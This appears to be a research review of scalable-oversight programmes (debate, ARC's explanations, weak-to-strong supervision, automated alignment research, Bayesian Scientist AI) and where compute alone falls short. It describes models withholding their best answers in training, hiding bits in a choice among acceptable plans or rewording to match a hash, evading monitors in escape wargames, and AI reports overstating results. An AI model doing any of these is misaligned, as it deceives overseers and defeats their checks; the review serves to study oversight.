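Better reasoning can also reduce the amount of data an overseer needs. Suppose one of 1,024 components is faulty, and a test shows whether a group of components includes the faulty one. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. Testing half of them together, then repeatedly halving the group that contains the fault, takes only ten. An AI that designs better experiments could therefore help with statistical limits as well as computational ones. It might also invent an instrument that overcomes an information-theoretic limit. But someone still has to build the instrument and run the experiment, and a test that gives the same reading for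 faulty and sound components can't find the fault, however the experiment is designed.

### Work without an automatic checker

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, which no program can grade. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to grade themselves wouldn't have solved the grading problem.

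These results fit the idea that AI is weaker where automatic checks are missing, but they don't prove that the missing checks cause the weakness. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks can overstate what a model can do at work. Many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Real work also requires models to gather context and use tools.

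The weakness may not last, either. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round that Hong and colleagues describe, with an average of 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's next release gained 17 points.

Epoch's staff could also tell good work from bad, though grading it took more effort than running a standard benchmark. So the study suggests that oversight is laborious, but doesn't show that it is impossible. An overseer faces a worse problem when even careful experts would accept a wrong answer, and each of the main research programmes has to deal with that possibility.

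### Debate

The theorems about debate treat the judge's weakness as a lack of compute, but researchers who develop debate say the method needs more than compute. AISI lists systematic human error, dependent evidence and debaters who withhold their best answers among the open problems.

Dependent evidence can make a judge far too confident. Suppose a debater presents 20 findings, each twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A judge who starts at even odds and treats the findings as independent will end up 99.9999% sure of the claim. If all 20 repeat a single source, the judge should be only 67% sure. The judge can't discover the shared source by doing more arithmetic, because that requires knowing where the findings came from.

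A debater that withholds its best answers is *exploration hacking*. Training can reinforce only the answers a model gives. If a model gives its best answer once in a billion attempts, a million attempts have a 0.1% chance of including it. More attempts would help if that rate were fixed, but a model that withholds answers on purpose can lower it. AISI suggests letting debaters build on solutions that are correct but not the best possible, and asks for a protocol with a proof that it works.

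Another problem arises when many answers are acceptable, as with research advice. If 1,024 plans look equally good to the judge, a model can hide ten bits of information in its choice among them, or pick the plan that would most help a later attack. One possible defence is to accept only text with a certain *hash value*, a short fingerprint computed from the text. That rules out most versions, but the model could keep rewording its preferred plan until the fingerprint matches, which would take about a thousand attempts on average for a ten-bit fingerprint. AISI therefore wants to restrict the important parts of a plan rather than its wording.

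AISI also says that the theorems give no guarantee for problems that have no perfect answer, where "the debate could output anything". AISI would like a weaker guarantee that debate returns the model's honest best guess.

Developers could test several of these conditions:

- Experts with plenty of time can answer the questions on which trained debates end. If their answers often differ from the judge's, the debates rest on unreliable verdicts.
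- Removing one source from a debate shows how many of the supposedly independent findings depend on it.
- If a model improves sharply after seeing a few expert solutions, when long debate training had no such effect, it may have been withholding its best answers.

### ARC's mechanistic explanations

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains why he has returned to ARC as executive director. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Monitoring AI systems, for example, would stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. ARC is meant as a backup in case existing methods fail in this way.

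ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second, riskier assumption is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Training finds complicated behaviours in neural networks, so a similar search would have to find explanations for them using a comparable amount of compute. Christiano puts the chance that the second assumption holds at less than 50%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks it may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

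The riskier assumption in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan is about computation, but the plan also needs information from outside the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which describes ARC's pipeline, gives an example in which a model takes a single number as input. The inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre, and the task is to estimate the model's average output. ARC would estimate the centre from T sample inputs and then analyse the model mechanistically. This is more accurate than running the model on the samples and averaging the outputs, but only by a constant factor. With either method, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples, however much compute ARC has.

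Christiano accepts that learning about the environment and testing the model's internal mechanisms are separate tasks, and makes separating them one of ARC's goals. The plan would fail if the samples left out a kind of input on which the model behaves badly. Developers might discover the omission only when the real failure rate turned out much higher than the estimate.

ARC's pipeline also needs a standard of good behaviour: a mathematically defined function, which may be slow to compute, that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. The researcher who wrote the account calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty is distinguishing an AI that improves the world from one that makes its user believe the world has improved. Better explanations of the model can't provide the standard, though they might help an overseer apply it.

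Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to recognise when a model performs well for the wrong reasons. According to the same account, nobody has formulated that hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

### Training strong models on weak supervision

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes weak-to-strong supervision as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the method at OpenAI in 2023, hoped that weak labels would be enough to bring out abilities the strong model already has.

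For this to work, the strong model must not learn the labeller's mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the model can't predict them and may become more accurate than the labeller. If they follow a pattern, training rewards the model for imitating them, as in the impossibility theorems on eliciting latent knowledge, and a more capable model can imitate them more exactly. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the strong models in their experiments imitated the errors of weak labellers.

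Developers can test whether the student is learning to imitate the teacher by using tasks where they have the correct answers but keep them out of training. If the student repeats the teacher's mistakes much more often than it makes other mistakes, it is learning to imitate. On tasks that nobody can check, developers would have to assume that the student behaves the same way.

They can also try to improve the labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares three ways for a weak judge to grade a stronger model's answer. The judge sees the answer alone, hears one model argue for it (*consultancy*), or also hears from a critic. The critic doesn't have to oppose an answer it considers correct. In earlier experiments, judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with human judges,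 many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. A critic who brings out that evidence gives the judge help that more thinking couldn't.

### Handing alignment research to AI systems

OpenAI's 2023 *superalignment* plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute. Of the programmes discussed here, this one relies most openly on compute. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that leading companies now say they are pursuing a more general goal, building automated AI researchers.

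More compute produces more research, but someone has to recognise which of it is good. This is easy for some results, because a computer can check a proof or measure the accuracy of a new training method. Owen and Bye tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, the AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

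The models' reports made the results sound better than the measurements showed they were. An overseer has no such measurement for checking a conceptual claim, such as that a new oversight method will still work on superhuman systems. Christiano worries that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" that aims at short-term performance. He also expects that people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them.

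AI systems may soon do much better than 15%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A plan to hand over more research as models improve would then depend on increasingly uncertain measurements.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap if AI reviewers help people check more work, or widen it if AI researchers produce more work to check. Even a company that could provide enough oversight might decide that it is too expensive or too slow.

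Developers could estimate how much reviewers miss by planting known errors in research reports. They should include errors that an AI has designed to be hard to find, because reviewers may catch most careless mistakes but few deliberate ones. The estimate would still not cover errors that neither the reviewers nor the test's designers would recognise.

### How oversight success falls as the gap grows

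Another way to oversee increasingly capable systems is to have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this *nested scalable oversight*. The paper estimates how well it would work by having language models play four games in which one side is the overseer and the other tries to defeat oversight.

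They measured ability with *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games out of eleven. Each model had a general rating, from a public comparison of chatbots, and separate ratings for each role in each game. From the relationship between these ratings, Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of successful oversight when the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's:

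| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | As general ability rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy through discussion | 13.5% | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | The judge improves, debaters stay about level |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for sabotage in a program | 10.0% | Saboteurs improve faster than auditors |
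| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | The monitor improves, the AI stays about level |

These figures already assume the best number of links in the chain. Every link has to succeed, so a chain of three links that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. The success rate falls further when the gap is wider than 400 points.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, at 51.7%. That is hardly better than chance, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The ratings are more encouraging, because judges improved with general ability and debaters didn't on three of the four sets of questions that Engels and colleagues tried. On the fourth, neither improved much.

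The estimated success rates for Mafia and Backdoor Code are similar, so they don't show that the overseer faces a different limit in each game. In Mafia, the villagers have only what the players say and do, so even a perfect reasoner might lack the evidence to find the enemy. In Backdoor Code, the auditor has the whole program and could use unlimited compute to find any input on which the program gives a wrong answer. More compute would therefore help the auditor much more than it would help an ideal villager.

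The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The models only followed instructions to play a hostile role, and people would often have spotted the backdoors easily. Stronger saboteurs were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them better. The calculation also assumes that failures at different links are independent.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) measures how far AI monitors fall short of an ideal one. The researchers controlled how much evidence each case contained. When there was none, the monitors performed at chance, which was the best possible result. When the evidence was strong enough for perfect accuracy (a total variation distance of 1), nine language models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program got every case right.

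The models had enough compute and all the evidence they needed for a trivial comparison, but they didn't identify what to compare. When told, they scored 99.7% and 100%. Supplying the procedure still left an average gap of 16.2 points, which the paper doesn't explain. It found no sign that more capable models had smaller gaps, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Carro and colleagues give another reason not to rely on general ability scores. They kept the same AI debaters but changed the judges, and found that weaker AI judges didn't correct their mistakes after a debate the way human judges had. Experiments that use AI judges, such as the ones Engels and colleagues ran, may therefore mislead us about how well debate helps people.

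### Bayesian "Scientist AI"

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would consider many possible explanations of the data and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each. AISI describes this work as extending scalable oversight to the Bayesian setting.

Compute is a serious limit here. AISI points out that exact Bayesian inference generally takes exponential time, even for networks of modest size, so a real system would have to approximate. It suggests a weaker requirement, perhaps only that the agents' answers can't be distinguished from the correct probabilities by looking at outcomes.

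Unlimited compute would give the exact probabilities, but these can still leave a question unanswered. Suppose a plan is safe according to one explanation and unsafe according to another, both explanations fit all the data equally well, and they started with equal probabilities. The correct probability that the plan is safe is then 50%, and more data of the same kind will not change it. If the system reports this 50%, the overseer knows to find a new kind of observation before approving the plan.

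However, the system can give this warning only if its set of explanations includes the unsafe one. Otherwise, it may report near certainty that the plan is safe. The proposal therefore needs the set to include the true explanation, with a starting probability that isn't too small. Dependent evidence is also a problem here, and AISI asks whether a Bayesian system could work with weaker assumptions about independence.

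Developers can test whether events that the system gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. This test would soon expose badly wrong probabilities for common events, but it is much less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The five programmes compared

| Programme | What more compute adds | What else it needs | Do researchers acknowledge this? | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
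| Debate | More capable debaters and longer searches for flaws | Reliable human answers, independent evidence and debaters who try their best | Yes, AISI lists all three as open problems | Experts reject many of the answers on which trained debates rest |
| ARC's explanations | A wider search for explanations | Representative inputs and a standard of good behaviour | Yes, both | Real failure rates far exceed the estimates |
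| Weak supervision | A more capable student | Mistakes in the labels that the student doesn't copy | Yes, Burns and colleagues discuss imitation | The student repeats its teacher's mistakes |
| AI-run alignment research | More research and more reviews | Someone who can recognise good research | Partly; Christiano raises the problem for conceptual work | Reviewers miss planted errors |
| Scientist AI | More accurate probabilities | The true explanation among those considered, and data that favour it | AISI raises the related problem of dependent evidence | Events rated at 1% happen far more often |

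Lechner and colleagues are right that much of the formal theory treats the overseer's weakness as computational. But their criticism overstates what researchers believe, because many of them name conditions other than compute themselves. The criticism applies most to AI-run alignment research, where extra compute produces research faster than anyone can judge the parts that have no checker. Researchers working on debate and ARC's programme are better placed to find out whether their approaches are wrong, because they have turned many of the missing conditions into specific open problems.
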